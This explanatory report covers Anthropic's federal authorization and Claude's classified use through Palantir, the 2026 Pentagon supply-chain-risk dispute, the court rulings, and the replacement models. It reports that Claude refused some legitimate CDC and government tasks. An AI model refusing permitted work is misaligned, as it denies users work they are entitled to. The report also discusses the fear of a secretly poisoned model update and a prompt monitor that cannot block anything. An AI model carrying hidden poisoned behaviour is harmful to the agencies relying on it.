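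Elon Musk's xAI is seeking FedRAMP High authorization by the older route, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* cites an estimate from the accounting firm Schellman that the process could take a couple of years. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that approval would undermine public trust in how the government adopts AI, because Grok gives biased answers. A FedRAMP review doesn't examine that kind of bias, so xAI could meet every requirement without addressing her objection.

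Anthropic's own application is for Claude Enterprise. FedRAMP shows it as not yet certified, with no agency authorizations, and Anthropic has no confirmed date.

### Is Palantir a gatekeeper?

Jessica Salmoiraghi of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told FedScoop that FedRAMP authorization becomes "a license to participate". If she is right, a company that can share its authorization has some power over who participates.

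Palantir does have such power over Claude for Government, because the product holds its High certification only as part of Palantir's package. If the two companies stopped working together, Anthropic would need another host or its own High certification, which for now requires a sponsoring agency. Anthropic's pending application is for Moderate, so it would not replace the current certification. Palantir also negotiates FedStart's prices in private while selling agencies its own AI platform, AIP, so some FedStart tenants may compete with it for the same budgets.

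But Palantir can't keep Claude away from civilian agencies. Agencies could get the model at High from Google before the FedStart deal, and they can now run much the same desktop application through Amazon. FedStart gives Anthropic a product it can sell and manage directly for agencies that don't want a separate contract with a cloud provider. That is worth paying for, but Anthropic could still have government customers without it. OpenAI and Perplexity have reached Moderate without Palantir, and agencies that add safeguards can use Moderate services even in high-impact systems.

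The charge is more convincing for small companies. Amazon and Google resell Claude because their customers ask for it, and they are unlikely to do the same for a little-known tool for sorting letters. The tool's maker would also have struggled to show the demand from five large agencies that FedRAMP wanted for priority treatment. A small company that needs High soon and has no sponsor has to rent space from a host. Palantir has competitors in that business, though one of them, Knox, is now also its partner. A small company that can make do with Moderate is much better off, because it can apply for 20x on its own.

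## How did Claude reach classified networks through Palantir, and who controlled its use?

In November 2024, months before joining FedStart, Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies inside Palantir's AIP. Claude would run on Amazon's cloud in Palantir's IL6 system, which can hold data classified up to Secret, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*. The companies expected agencies to use Claude to find patterns in large amounts of data, review documents and inform urgent decisions.

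Agencies have used Claude since that year. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the company trained Claude Gov to handle classified documents, which the commercial Claude may refuse to work with.

### Why this was not FedStart

A FedStart customer brings its own product into Palantir's cloud and sells it to agencies itself. Under the 2024 agreement, by contrast, the product was Palantir's AIP, and Claude was a component of it. Anthropic supplied the model to Palantir, the contractor that dealt with the Pentagon, so Anthropic didn't need to take its own application through an IL6 review.

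FedStart may be able to host an outside company's product at IL6 through PFCS Forward. However, Palantir markets FedStart for FedRAMP High and IL5, and none of the customers discussed earlier has announced an IL6 approval.

Anthropic went through a separate review as a company. After 18 months of vetting, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects.

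### Four kinds of control

Suppose an analyst on a Secret network asks AIP to summarize every report about a foreign weapons depot. AIP finds the reports, sends them to Claude and displays the answer. Four kinds of control affect what happens:

| Control | Who holds it | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and usage policy | Anthropic writes the policy, and the contractor that runs the platform agrees to it | Which uses are allowed |
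| Technical access | Anthropic until it delivers the model, then the operators of the classified system | Who can read the request, replace the model or switch it off |
| Platform settings | Palantir and the agency's administrators | Which models the analyst can choose and which reports they can reach |
| The agency's own rules | The Pentagon | Who has to check the summary before anyone acts on it |

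Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

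If the analyst asked for profiles of thousands of Americans instead, the policy would forbid it, but Anthropic wouldn't see the request. Claude might refuse because of its training. If it didn't, only the platform's settings or the Pentagon's own rules could stop the analyst.

### What Anthropic could see and change

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. The lawsuits produced the best public evidence about technical access.

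Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had written the four-page memo behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, and the government did not rebut these points:

- Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts.
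- It can't access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems.
- A deployed model doesn't change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one completely.
- Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

The government then changed its argument. On March 17 Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he submitted a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only updates. The government's lawyers eventually said the Pentagon's "true concern" was that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly "poisoned", rather than real-time access.

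This second worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic acknowledged that it can influence how its models work for the Pentagon, though only before deployment. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model on prompts that resemble real work, but such tests could miss a behavior that appears only in rare situations. Tests of any other company's model have the same limitation. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box", so its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

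Training can also interfere with an agency's work without any sabotage. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, but the government's lawyers cited the incident repeatedly.

### Claude in Maven

Claude's best-known military use was in Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for targeting and other military work. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Maven reportedly still used Claude when the US-Israeli war on Iran began the next day.

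Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

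Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). It is believable that he didn't know, since Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, but this also means Anthropic can't check whether the Pentagon follows the usage policy. Even if Claude did help with the strike, the Pentagon may not have broken the policy, because Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, which is different from helping to plan strikes that a person approves.

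How much that approval is worth depends partly on how long the person has to look. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar presented this as a benefit of AI and denied that AI picks the targets. But four hours for 1,000 strikes leaves about 14 seconds for each. Other people may check the targets before or after the planning, so this doesn't show that nobody reviews them properly. Still, we can learn little from the assurance that a human decides unless we know the Pentagon's procedures, which neither Anthropic nor Palantir sets.

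### How the dispute began

The dispute began over a different system, GenAI.mil, the military's new platform for generative AI. When the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on it in the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

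Anthropic defended the limit on autonomous warfare because it believed Claude wasn't reliable enough, and a mistake could kill civilians or American troops. It defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI can do with huge amounts of information about Americans. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it couldn't accept these terms.

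The Pentagon's view was that the law and the military's commanders should decide how it uses its tools, and that a vendor should have no veto. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Two incidents added to the Pentagon's distrust, though the sides describe them differently:

- Michael said that in a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operations.
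- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a comment to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no action by Anthropic to stop it.

Having to call Anthropic for an exception would have been a serious problem for the Pentagon in a fast-moving operation. But Anthropic had no access to the running model, so it had no technical means of enforcing the requirement. If the Pentagon had gone ahead without calling, it would have been breaking a contract.

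On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

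Trump issued his order to all federal agencies the next day. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal papers followed on March 3. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, when he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon also canceled its own July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

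### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, which send appeals to different courts. This is why Anthropic could win one case and lose the other:

| Law | Definition of the risk, in part | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Federal district court in Northern California | Anthropic won on August 27 |
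| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court | The Pentagon won 2-1 on September 25 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the first law targets covert acts and hacks, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude, and the Pentagon raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public.

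The judge also thought the government's conduct didn't fit its stated fear. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. According to news reports the court cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

Lin struck down the designation and ruled against the agencies that had cut off Claude on Trump's orders. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

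The America First Policy Institute, which sided with the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to "operational uncertainty". On this view, a military that depends on a model needs to know in advance that the vendor won't dispute a lawful use. That is a good reason to choose another vendor but a weaker one for the designation, because the Pentagon could already end contracts that no longer suited it.

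According to the law firm Jones Walker, the D.C. Circuit had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed to doubt that the answer would be enough for Anthropic to win. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

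They formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. He rejected the First Amendment claim because, in the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

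The main legal question was what "manipulate" means. The majority read it as skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, and that the majority's reading makes a vendor a supply chain risk for being willing to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

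The laws' different wording explains part of the split, but the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Henderson's objection seems strong to me on the practical consequences, because every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority's reading could therefore cover any of these companies if the Pentagon decided that a refusal threatened national security.

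 The decision does not affect Claude for Government's availability to civilian agencies.

Contractors have less certainty. In the California case, the Justice Department said that a contractor could still use Claude to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That statement concerned the designation that Lin later struck down. The government told the D.C. Circuit that the surviving designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts.

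Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

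### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. They had not quite finished by the deadline at the start of September. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

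On October 11 Sankar said on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without affecting operations. He said it now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael had said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

Both men have reasons to describe the move as easy. Michael led the negotiations that failed, and Palantir sells a platform on which customers can switch models. Neither gave test results or error rates, so the claim of "no operational impact" is hard to evaluate. Michael admitted that, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model.

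Maven's users got the new models in much the same way as they got Claude, as options inside Palantir's software. Sankar said that the people who build AI applications there choose which model to use. It is less clear how the new models are hosted because, as Vincent noted, the Pentagon's systems differ in their suppliers, deployment methods and security levels. GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, got its versions of ChatGPT and Grok separately in August.

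### Nemotron and control of the weights

In June 2026 Palantir announced a service for running Nvidia's Nemotron models in what it calls sovereign environments, including classified ones. An agency can adapt a model to its own work by training it further on records of how employees use it. Edwards (2026) reports in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* that the service combines Nvidia's computing platform with Palantir's AIP, Foundry and Apollo, and keeps each customer's data separate.

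Nemotron is an open-weight model, which means Nvidia publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. An agency can keep its own copy on an isolated network and continue using it even if Nvidia stops releasing new versions. If the model refuses too many legitimate requests, the agency can retrain it without asking Nvidia for a new one.

This would have removed much of the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic for updates, but the "black box" problem would have remained, because an agency that has the weights still can't predict how the model will behave in every situation. The agency also has to do more of the testing, since its retrained model is no longer the one Nvidia tested. And if it relies on Palantir's tools to train and deploy the model, it replaces some of its dependence on the model's developer with dependence on Palantir.
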